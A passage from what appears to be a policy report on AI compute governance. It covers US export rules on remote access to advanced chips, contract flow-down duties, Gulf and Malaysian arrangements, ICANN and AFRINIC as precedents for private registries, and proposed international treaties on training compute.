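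National Law Review estimates that it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach the threshold, but only 223 of its newer B300s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", sites whose networks let them share work as one system.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether operators must also add together the computing power rented by different customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same operator. Each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million.

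BIS also reads a 2023 control broadly, maintaining that it has always covered data centres where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. A Chinese company that rents 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre would fall under this older control, even though those chips total less than 5 million TPP. The new rule would cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a large site, although that is only 1% of the capacity.

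The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that users see. It also does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips inside them. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule. This is a strange gap if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

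Holland & Knight explain that foundries and chip packagers now also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers based outside Taiwan and a list of US partner countries can't be "authorized". This will immediately disrupt companies in Israel that BIS has not already approved.

### From the chip seller to the end customer

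Suppose an American supplier sells 1,000 B300s to a data centre in Norway. The operator rents them all to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 300 to a software company in Dubai. The software company uses them to train a model for a client in Frankfurt, whose parent company is in Shanghai. National Law Review puts a B300 at about 54,000 TPP:

300 × 54,000 = 16.2 million aggregate TPP

That is above the threshold, and the restriction applies even though no Chinese company has rented a chip. According to the rule's preamble, the restriction extends to customers that train models for a restricted company, take part in the training, or merely provide the company with models.

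The American supplier is four contracts away from the Frankfurt client. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS treats that as a red flag and, unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

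This presumption treats unexplained ignorance as knowledge, so a supplier can't ask few questions and later plead ignorance, as it could under many laws. The supplier must get answers, apply for a licence or keep the chips. To answer the supplier, the operator must ask the reseller, which must in turn ask the software company.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends bans on restricted use and resale, along with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that companies may have to amend existing agreements at two levels, between the data centre and its customers and between those customers and their own. In the Norwegian example, the contracts would probably need these terms:

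| Contract | Terms to add |
|---|---|
| Supplier and data centre | Access to the data centre's customer checks; a duty to report changes of use |
| Data centre and reseller | Identity, ownership and activities of the reseller's customers; a ban on unlicensed restricted use; audit, suspension and termination |
| Reseller and software company | The same disclosures and ban; the names of clients for whom the company trains or provides models |
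| Software company and client | A declaration of the client's ultimate parent |

The rule dictates little of this wording. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes one notice it does require: a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that using the chips above the threshold for restricted companies would require a licence. Katten add that the notice must be in writing. BIS mostly relies on each company's fear of being unable to answer questions from the company above it, whereas ICANN's registry agreement has an express flow-down clause.

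The duty also continues after the sale. Suppose the reseller had only Norwegian customers when the chips arrived and took on the software company a year later. BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Norway, even though the chips had stayed in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the data centre's owner, operator or other party making the transfer must then get a licence, even if that party had no role in the original export.

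The duty therefore partly solves the problem that chips keep working after their designer has sold them, because it binds the operator for as long as it has the chips. It is harder to see what BIS could do to an operator that had no American assets and never wanted another American chip.

The reseller and the software company may never possess the chips, so a contract is the surest way to bind them. If the reseller lies about its customers, the operator can switch off its capacity at once and sue it later. But a signed declaration may not be enough to protect the operator from BIS, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. For example, an operator would be unwise to rely on a declaration from a small Dubai company that rents 300 B300s without any obvious means of paying for them.

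Banks may add contractual requirements of their own. Katten advises lenders to check that borrowers comply with the rule and to broaden the loan terms that define which breaches count as a default. A data centre could then lose its financing over a customer it failed to identify, even if BIS never opened a case.

### The February deadline and the monthly reports

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. An application still pending on that date is not enough. Those that continue without a licence face "future export restrictions". The provision does not expressly define a "significant volume of compute power", so some operators can't be sure that the deadline applies to them.

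The treatment of recommender systems is also unclear. The text exempts them if the supplier files certain details, such as the customer and the computing capacity, but Katten found a passage in the preamble under which the operators serving them also need a licence after 90 days. An operator that can't predict what BIS will decide, or when, may decide that dropping its Chinese customers is safer than applying for a licence.

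The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report shipments to them monthly, by the first business day of the month after the transaction. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) lists the report's contents as the items, their TPP, the parties and the destination.

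If an exporter sent 10,000 B300s to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia in January, it would report 540 million TPP at the start of February. Over time, BIS could build a fairly good list of the chips that American companies receive in the five countries. This reporting is the part of the rule most like a compute registry, though it would record deliveries and not how the chips were used.

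### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS advised in 2009 that export rules did not cover cloud computing, reasoning that a cloud provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. It confirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. BIS has now issued the rule under its existing powers.

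BIS already restricted shipments of the same chips to the same companies, so it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That argument is reasonable for a new shipment to a data centre with known Chinese customers, but weaker for chips that have been in the same building for years, where BIS is in effect licensing a service.

BIS's reading of the 2023 control is even more doubtful. If it is right, companies that followed BIS's published advice on cloud computing may have been breaking the law for three years, and BIS suggests that they report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deals "significant but contestable".

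In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. If a court or a later administration narrowed the rule, the new clauses would stay in private contracts until the parties removed them. But a supplier that no longer risked a penalty would have much less reason to check its customers' answers.

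### The approved data centres that BIS abandoned

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had earlier created a programme that offered data centres a standing approval to receive advanced chips, so that suppliers would not need a separate licence for each shipment. In return, an applicant might have to give detailed information about its customers and security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The host country also had to give the US government assurances about the technology.

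In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration built this programme into a much larger scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added controls on the unpublished weights, or learned numbers, of the most advanced models. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with an exemption for companies in 18 allies and partners. For many other countries, BIS would have presumed approval of licence applications up to a national cap.

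The rule split the programme for data centres into two kinds of approval. According to Mondaq, companies from the United States and certain allies could apply for a "universal" approval to build in most of the world. Companies with this approval had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. A company with a million identical chips could have placed at most 70,000 in India, for example. A "national" approval allowed a company to build in specified places up to a specified size.

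Both kinds of approval came with reporting duties. The scheme was probably the closest any government has come to a compute registry that benefits the companies listed in it, because an approved company could expand without waiting for further licences.

After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the programme for data centres. A government can thus quickly withdraw the approvals that make registration attractive, even after companies have planned around them.

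BIS still attaches similar conditions to sales in China itself. Under a rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), a supplier seeking a licence to export certain chips to China must show that the buyer will use rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Shipments of the product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of shipments to US customers.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

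Companies can also negotiate such duties one deal at a time. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates with close ties to the ruling family. American officials had worried about G42's links to China, and G42 had promised to phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

The name is misleading because the agreement is between the two companies. They drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments and described it as binding. In their announcement, they promised in general terms to follow US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. The text has stayed confidential, so outsiders can't tell which customers G42 must refuse, what it must report or what counts as a breach.

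Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. This is a better remedy than most cloud contracts offer. Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts, and it could pursue G42's assets in other countries.

But Microsoft is also a shareholder in G42, and Smith joined its board. A large penalty would reduce the value of Microsoft's investment and damage a business relationship it wants to expand. Without the agreement's text, it is also impossible to know whether either government can enforce it if Microsoft chooses not to.

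The US government has more dependable leverage, because Microsoft needs its permission to send chips to the Emirates. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had since approved the equivalent of another 60,400. Officials can ask how G42 is behaving each time Microsoft makes a new request, whatever the contract allows Microsoft to do.

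### From company promises to government promises

Later deals in the Gulf involved governments more directly. In May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced an AI partnership and plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

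Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not specify in its announcement. A private agreement may have seemed natural when Microsoft was taking the chips to the Gulf. Once G42 and Humain could buy chips themselves, the US government could set conditions in their licences and refuse the next order if either company broke them.

Approved status still matters in the Emirates. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips there but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities. This gives those companies an advantage over local rivals, and they would lose it if they lost their approval.

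A draft US rule of March 2026 would have tied large chip orders in general to assurances between governments. The November rule pressures host countries with the threat of penalties. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It may also blacklist the companies involved.

Assurances and threats are both meant to make up for the limits of contracts. Under its contract, an American supplier can demand a Malaysian data centre's customer records, but it can't search the building, question the staff or compel the landlord next door to talk. The host government can do all of this under its own law.

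### Malaysia asks its data centres to declare their chips

Malaysia is one of the five countries the rule singles out. It was already under American pressure over diversion, and since July 2025 it has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. The government can't learn from these permits who is using the chips that stay in the country.

In November 2026, the week before BIS released its rule, the trade minister announced that data centres in Malaysia will have to disclose the GPUs they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The announcement suggests the ministry does not yet have a reliable count of the AI chips in the country. Customs records are a poor substitute because their codes group AI servers with many other kinds of computer.

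Many operators would struggle to supply the missing figures because they often provide only the building, electricity and cooling, while tenants import and install their own servers. These operators sell capacity in megawatts and can read it off a meter, but they may have no right to open a tenant's racks and count the chips.

A disclosure law would therefore have to place the duty on whoever imports the chips or require landlords to write it into their leases. The second option would apply the American method within Malaysia. The landlord would require a declaration from its tenant, and the tenant would require one from any company whose servers it hosted. If a declaration were missing, the landlord would be in breach of Malaysian law.

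The proposed figures for chips and electricity would be more useful together than apart. A site with 10,000 H100s uses roughly 10 megawatts, so if an operator declared 2,000 H100s but drew 10 megawatts for AI work, the ministry would have good reason to visit. The electricity reading is also harder to falsify, since the power company has its own record.

Malaysia's figures could also be compared with American records. Exporters will tell BIS about chips they send to American companies in Malaysia, and BIS will have licence files for most other recipients. If the two governments matched those records against the declarations, they could find shipments that left the United States but never appeared in a Malaysian data centre. Neither set of records would show whether a Chinese company was renting the chips through a reseller, so BIS would still depend on the chain of contracts for that information.

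### Could the same chain carry reports of training runs?

BIS built this system to deny computing power to rivals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying, "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Under the rule, an American developer could rent 100,000 B300s in Norway and train the world's most capable model on them, and no one would have to report the run.

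The 12 million TPP threshold would be a poor trigger for such reports anyway, because it measures computing capacity but not how long that capacity is used. On the usual assumption of 40% utilisation, a Chinese company with 700 H100s would stay below 12 million TPP but could perform almost 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, well above the EU's threshold. One that rented 800 H100s for a day would exceed 12 million TPP but perform less than 3 × 10²² FLOP.

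A safety regulator could adapt the method, though, by requiring suppliers to ask whether a data centre's customers had registered their large training runs, and to treat a missing answer as a reason to withhold chips. The data centre's operator would put the question to the developer through the same contracts, and could check the answer against its records of chip-hours.

The export rule is effective because every supplier of American chips has to ask this question, and because knowingly shipping without a licence is a crime. If a chip maker asked without a government requiring it and the data centre declined to answer, the chip maker could ship the chips anyway and face no penalty. If it didn't, a competitor might.

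A serious drawback of using BIS itself for safety reports is that foreign developers would be sending details of their training runs to an agency whose job is to restrict what rivals can train. A Chinese company would almost certainly refuse, and even a European one might wonder whether its report would affect its next order of chips.

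## What happens when a state overrides a private regime?

A private compute registry would spare foreign developers from reporting to the US Commerce Department, but the registry and its members would still be subject to national law. Private bodies that run parts of the internet have faced this problem for almost thirty years. In some cases a state or court got what it wanted within days, while in others the private body continued as before.

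### A German registrar stops collecting data

ICANN's contract with registrars used to require them to collect three sets of contact details for each domain name: the owner's, an administrative contact's and a technical contact's. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply on 25 May 2018, generally limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. EPAG, a German registrar, told ICANN that it would stop collecting the administrative and technical contacts' details from that day because it believed that collecting them would break the law.

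ICANN applied for an injunction the same day, and the Regional Court of Bonn (2018) refused it on 29 May. According to ICANN's summary (2018), the court found that ICANN had not shown it needed the extra details, because a customer could enter the same ones in all three places. The court also reasoned that the owner's details should be enough to deal with crime and other misuse.

The court also relied on the principle that a party can demand performance of a contract only if that performance is lawful. In its appeal, ICANN (2018) accepted this principle but argued that it didn't excuse EPAG if there was a lawful way to collect the data. The Appellate Court of Cologne (2018) rejected the appeal on 1 August. It found no urgent need for an injunction, according to Pinsent Masons' *ICANN loses injunction bid in dispute over WHOIS data in Germany*. A last request for review failed in September,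 and ICANN (2018) noted that the Cologne court had never ruled on what the GDPR required.

This defeat was legally narrow, because ICANN could still have brought a full lawsuit, but its practical effect was much larger. ICANN's permanent policy on registration data, in force since August 2025, drops the administrative contact and makes the technical contact optional for registrars everywhere. A European law thus helped to change a contractual duty for companies in China and the United States.

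A compute registry that collected personal details of developers' owners and staff would likewise have to explain why it needed each field.

### Ukraine asks ICANN to remove .ru

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, ICANN received a letter from Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asking for "strict sanctions" against Russia (Fedorov, 2022). According to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*, he wanted ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian endings, help revoke the security certificates of websites using them, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

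ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later. His letter, quoted in part in InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022), said that ICANN's policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain ending unilaterally, and that it could not act on one country's request about operations inside another. He wrote that its mission did not extend to sanctions or punishment, "regardless of the provocations". RIPE NCC also refused.

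ICANN successfully refused Ukraine's request to remove .ru, but Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN. The United States did, and it never ordered the removal. In April 2022, the US Treasury exempted internet communications, including domain registration, from its sanctions on Russia.

SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, also describes itself as neutral, but it disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022 because EU law required it to. ICANN's refusal over .ru is therefore good evidence that it can resist a foreign government, but almost no evidence that it could resist its own.

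### What the United States kept after 2016

Until 1 October 2016, the US Commerce Department had to authorise every change to the root. When the operator of an ending asked for a change, ICANN's staff checked the request and sent it to the department. Once the department authorised it, Verisign, the American company that runs .com, edited the root. The department was supposed to check only that ICANN had followed its procedures, and it is not known to have used this step to remove a country's ending.

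The government had asserted its authority before ICANN existed. In January 1998, Jon Postel, the engineer who administered the root under a government contract, asked eight root server operators to copy the list from his computer instead of the usual company's, and they did. A White House adviser told him to reverse the change, and he did so within about a week.

The Commerce Department was less successful over .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites. In August 2005, it asked ICANN to delay approval, and ICANN rejected the application in 2007. An independent review found against ICANN in 2010, and ICANN's board approved .xxx the following year. The department criticised the decision but allowed .xxx into the internet's root zone.

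Since 2016, the United States' main leverage has come from ordinary law. ICANN is a Californian non-profit, so it sometimes needs a Treasury licence to deal with people in countries under sanctions, and it has warned applicants that the Treasury could refuse. Verisign must obey American courts too. In 2012, US authorities seized the gambling domain bodog.com through Verisign, although its owner had registered it with a Canadian company. In 2021, they seized presstv.com, which belonged to an Iranian state broadcaster. The broadcaster continued at presstv.ir, which Verisign does not control.

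American courts can also protect ICANN. Victims of terrorism who held unpaid judgments against Iran tried to seize .ir, Iran's country-code domain. A federal appeals court refused to allow it in 2016, largely because the transfer would harm others who relied on the domain name system. The US government had supported ICANN's position.

### National endings

Many operators of country-code internet domains, such as .uk, have no binding contract with ICANN. Some have only exchanged letters with it, and their payments to it are voluntary. ICANN's policies for these domains bind only operators that have joined its country-code organisation, and those operators are exempt where a policy conflicts with their country's law.

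A state usually wins disputes over its own country-code internet domain. South Africa passed a law in 2002 that put .za under a new authority. The volunteer who ran the domain objected and moved its master file abroad, but ICANN later transferred .za to the authority.

This light relationship has kept almost every country in one root, since governments gain little by leaving a system that requires so little of them. A compute registry could probably attract governments the same way, by listing their data centres without imposing duties. But it would get little information from governments that preferred not to give it.

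### A registry that lost control of itself

AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius, distributes internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean. From 2013, it allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. IPv4 addresses are an older kind and are now scarce.

AFRINIC later accused the company of breaching its service agreement, which says that addresses are not property and that a member in breach may have to return them. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa's 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses* reports that AFRINIC's North American counterpart concluded that most of the addresses were in use outside Africa, though that finding is disputed.

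When AFRINIC tried to reclaim the addresses in 2021, Cloud Innovation got a court order to stop it. In July, the company got a second order that froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* shows that this order became void in October, but the lawsuits continued.

On 12 September 2023, the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed an outside receiver to preserve AFRINIC's assets and organise the election of a new board. AFRINIC appealed, which delayed the receivership until October 2024. A second receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over in February 2025.

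ICANN, which had recognised AFRINIC as the region's registry in 2005, asked the court in June 2025 to order changes to the committee choosing election candidates. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) reports that the judge held that ICANN had no standing and said ICANN was not "acting reasonably and responsibly". The election took place, but the receiver annulled it after suspected irregularities in the use of powers of attorney.

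Kurt Erik Lindqvist, ICANN's chief executive, warned in *ICANN's Open Letter to the Mauritius Minister of Information Technology* (2025) that ICANN might formally review AFRINIC's compliance. He was still asking whether AFRINIC had working backups and had put its registration data in escrow. ICANN would have known the answer for a domain registry such as .com, because such registries must deposit their data regularly.

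In July 2025, Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind AFRINIC up. The prime minister responded by making AFRINIC a "declared company", a status that offers some protection from winding-up, according to ISPA's *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025).

AFRINIC's members elected a board in September 2025, and in May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the winding-up case. But the receiver was still in place in November 2026. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that the two organizations were then arguing over whether Cloud Innovation was a full legal member, which affects who can vote and appoint directors. AFRINIC has chosen a chief executive to start in January 2027, but the board needed the receiver's consent, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026).

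AFRINIC reported in March 2026 that it was still distributing addresses, and it held a policy meeting in Cape Town that November, so "paralysed" is now too strong a word. An unnamed judge told CircleID that the winding-up petition is expected back in court in February 2027, but no published order confirms that date.

A member of AFRINIC used the courts to resist the registry's rules, and the government intervened on the registry's side. No government had set out to take over the registry. At an assumed price of $20 each, the disputed IP addresses would be worth about $126 million, a little less than the estimated cost of one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute registry that could cut off a developer's chips would face members with far more money at stake.

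### Independence or tolerance?

In these cases, a private body generally survived when the objecting state had no power over it, or when the state with power over it wanted it to survive. It yielded when a court could give orders to the registry itself or to the company holding the data.

A private regime's location determines which courts have jurisdiction over it. RISC-V, a body that sets an open standard for chip designs, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade policy. The move gave the organisation some protection, but its American members still have to obey US export law. Basing a compute registry in Geneva would likewise not free Nvidia from that law.

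Neutrality gives a private body a reason to refuse every government's requests, even those most people sympathise with, and gives rival governments a reason to stay in the regime. Narrow scope reduces the number of disputes, and ICANN could tell Ukraine that sanctions were outside its mission. But AFRINIC's scope was also narrow, and a member with valuable addresses still sued it.

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, thinks that bodies like ICANN can gain real independence from states. In *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (CircleID, 2022), he argued that ICANN's purpose was to keep internet administration away from governments and their conflicts. He warned that if its chief executive could remove .ru because of public outrage, its rules and procedures would be meaningless, and other governments would soon make their own demands. He added that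 Ukrainian networks could block Russian traffic themselves, without any change to the DNS root. In his book *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017), he had gone further, arguing that internet users and operators could govern themselves as a transnational community.

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that the internet's private institutions depend on governments that can use force within their territory. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2004 that powerful states hand tasks to private bodies when it suits them and can take those tasks back.

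Mueller can point out that the United States gave up its authority over the root in 2016 and has not taken it back. His opponents can answer that it gave it up voluntarily. ICANN has also stayed in California and has never had to choose between its own policies and a direct order from the US government to remove a country from the root.

State tolerance seems to explain more of the outcomes than independence does. But Mueller is right that a state can come to harm its own interests by ending a private regime's independence. If the United States forced ICANN to delete .ru, other countries would have good reason to build their own root, and American companies would lose part of a worldwide network. The prospect of that damage protects ICANN more than its legal status does, and a compute registry would need a similar deterrent.

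### Military and state-owned compute

Governments are already large users of AI chips. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced that one of its national laboratories would get Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which is enough for a frontier training run.

Cloud providers also run separate data centres for secret work. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for the US government, split between top-secret, secret and less sensitive facilities. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, that is enough to power about 1.3 million of them, more than Anthropic was estimated to use at the end of 2025.

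A contract with Amazon could nominally cover these chips, but the government would almost certainly insist on an exemption, and a registry would have little leverage against it. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before others. The Act also shields the company from damages if obeying makes it break another contract. If Nvidia had promised to supply only registered data centres, it would probably still have to supply an unregistered military one.

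An exemption would also damage the rest of the registry. Chips in a secret government data centre would appear in Nvidia's sales records but not in Amazon's entries, just as smuggled chips would. Amazon could explain the gap only by revealing how many chips the government used. A dishonest provider could also hide a commercial training run by calling it classified.

The provider could partly solve this by reporting a single total for exempt chips, confirmed by a government official, without giving their locations or uses. The United States does something similar with its intelligence budget, publishing the total but keeping most of the details secret. But rivals would learn something important if the total jumped by 200,000 chips in a quarter, so a government might refuse.

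### Orders to stay silent

A secrecy order can prevent a company from reporting even its commercial work. In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its users' encrypted backups. British law forbids companies from revealing such orders without permission. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users but did not confirm that the order existed.

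A cloud provider under a similar order might have to leave a customer out of its monthly report. The disclosure clause in the model cloud contract would not override the order, because it waives only the confidentiality that the parties owe each other. If the registry treated the omission as a breach and suspended the provider, it would be punishing the provider for obeying the law.

The contract could instead let the provider mark a field "withheld" without giving a reason, and bar it from knowingly filing a false figure. Some internet companies use a related method called a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop publishing if they receive one. A government could forbid both, since even the word "withheld" reveals that something is hidden. The registry would then contain an inaccurate entry that looked complete.

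### Laws against obeying foreigners

Blocking laws forbid companies from complying with certain foreign demands. The EU's blocking law forbids European companies from following the American sanctions it lists, such as those on Iran. In 2018, after the United States renewed its sanctions, Deutsche Telekom's German business cancelled an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the law applied even though no American authority had ordered the cancellation, and that a national court could annul the cancellation unless doing so would harm the company disproportionately.

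The EU's blocking statute covers only the American measures on its list, so it would not apply to a purely private registry. But if the US government made registration a condition for buying chips, the EU could add that rule to the list. A European cloud provider that suspended an unregistered customer might then have to restore the customer's service.

China's laws are a more immediate obstacle. Its Data Security Law requires official approval before a company gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency, and other rules restrict exports of data that officials consider important. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions against them. A registry that shared records with the US government would give Chinese courts a reason to treat its suspensions as foreign sanctions. Even if it shared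 nothing, Chinese officials might doubt that an American chip maker was acting independently.

### When a government tells its companies to leave

A government can also forbid its companies from dealing with a registry. Private bodies tend to obey such rules quickly, and sometimes too broadly. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, the IEEE, an engineers' association based in New York, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. The IEEE lifted the ban a few days later, when the Commerce Department clarified that the rules did not require it.

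A government might be able to make a company leave the regime without issuing an order. Nvidia, for example, needs export licences for many of its foreign sales, so a hint from the Commerce Department could be enough. A contract could require six months' notice of withdrawal, as domain registries must give when they reject an amendment, but a court in the company's own country would not enforce the notice period against a lawful government order.

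All the main designers of AI chips except Huawei are American. If the United States told its designers to withdraw from a registry that relied on them for sales records and sanctions, the registry would collapse, wherever it was based.

### Is compute more likely to be overridden than domain names?

A state is probably more likely to override a compute registry than the internet's domain name root, because countries want different things from the two systems. The root is valuable because everyone shares it, so a government that damaged it would harm its own citizens and companies. Much of the strategic value of compute comes from having more than a rival, or from the rival not knowing how much one has, and a government that left a compute registry would keep all its chips.

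Governments also have reasons to tolerate a registry. They want to know what their rivals are building, and American officials already rely on private companies to find out who is renting chips. Governments can accept a duty to report more easily than a limit on training. They may therefore be most tempted to take the registry's records rather than close it. The host country could demand the full records with a secret court order, and companies elsewhere would stop filing honestly if they suspected it had done so.

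Governments will almost certainly exempt military compute from a private registry, and they will probably demand access to its records at some point. They have less reason to order companies to leave the registry in ordinary times, when it does little to hinder them. They would be much more likely to do so in a war or an openly declared AI race, which is also when other countries would most want reliable figures. If companies left, the existing records would quickly lose their value as new, unregistered chips outnumbered the registered ones.

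## Can states bind themselves to a compute registry?

A private registry cannot stop a government from seizing its records, exempting military chips or ordering companies to leave the registry. Other governments could discourage all three if they had agreed to protect the registry and could penalize any government that broke the agreement. Several proposals would have states accept duties of this kind.

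### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Member states would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and write them into their own laws. The organisation would then check each state's law and its enforcement. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

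In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Each new member would then increase the pressure on other countries to join, so a few major countries could start the scheme.

The idea of having an international organisation assess countries' AI rules comes from bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explains that such bodies monitor whether jurisdictions adopt best practice, and sometimes whether they enforce it. These bodies don't have to inspect every bank. For compute, one standard could be that a country's data centres file with a shared registry. The organisation would assess fewer than 200 governments instead of tens of thousands of data centres.

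The import ban looks hard to enforce because a customs officer can't tell whether the maker of a car part designed it with a model hosted in an uncertified country. The ban on chip exports would probably account for most of the plan's effect, since officers can count chips in a crate. The plan also leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, where they have the most reason to hide compute.

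Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to harmonise and monitor national rules on frontier AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would then forbid the export of advanced chips to countries without a certified regime. This would give Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates a strong incentive to adopt one, because they import all their advanced chips. The incentive would be weaker for China, which increasingly makes its own, and there would be hardly any for the United States, whose companies design most of the world's supply.

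### A treaty that limits training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, go much further. They want to halt progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold. Colossus 2 could pass that limit in about half an hour, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much compute as it allows.

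To enforce the limits, the treaty would bring nearly all AI chips under supervision. Countries would have 120 days to inventory their chips and consolidate them in monitored facilities, and would have to give 14 days' notice of transfers. If the world has 20.2 million AI chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten calculate, inspectors would have to account for about 168,000 a day to meet the deadline. The deadline seems very optimistic, because nobody has a central record of the older chips.

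Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place. At the usual 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform

16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

A cluster at the treaty's size limit would pass 10²² FLOP, where runs start to need approval, in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The limit therefore supports the ban fairly well, but small operators could easily do runs that need approval without asking for it. Better algorithms would let the same five years of computing produce a more capable model, which is partly why the treaty also restricts research on algorithms.

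The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, and that verification could leak sensitive information.

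| Proposal | What states declare | Who verifies it | What follows a breach |
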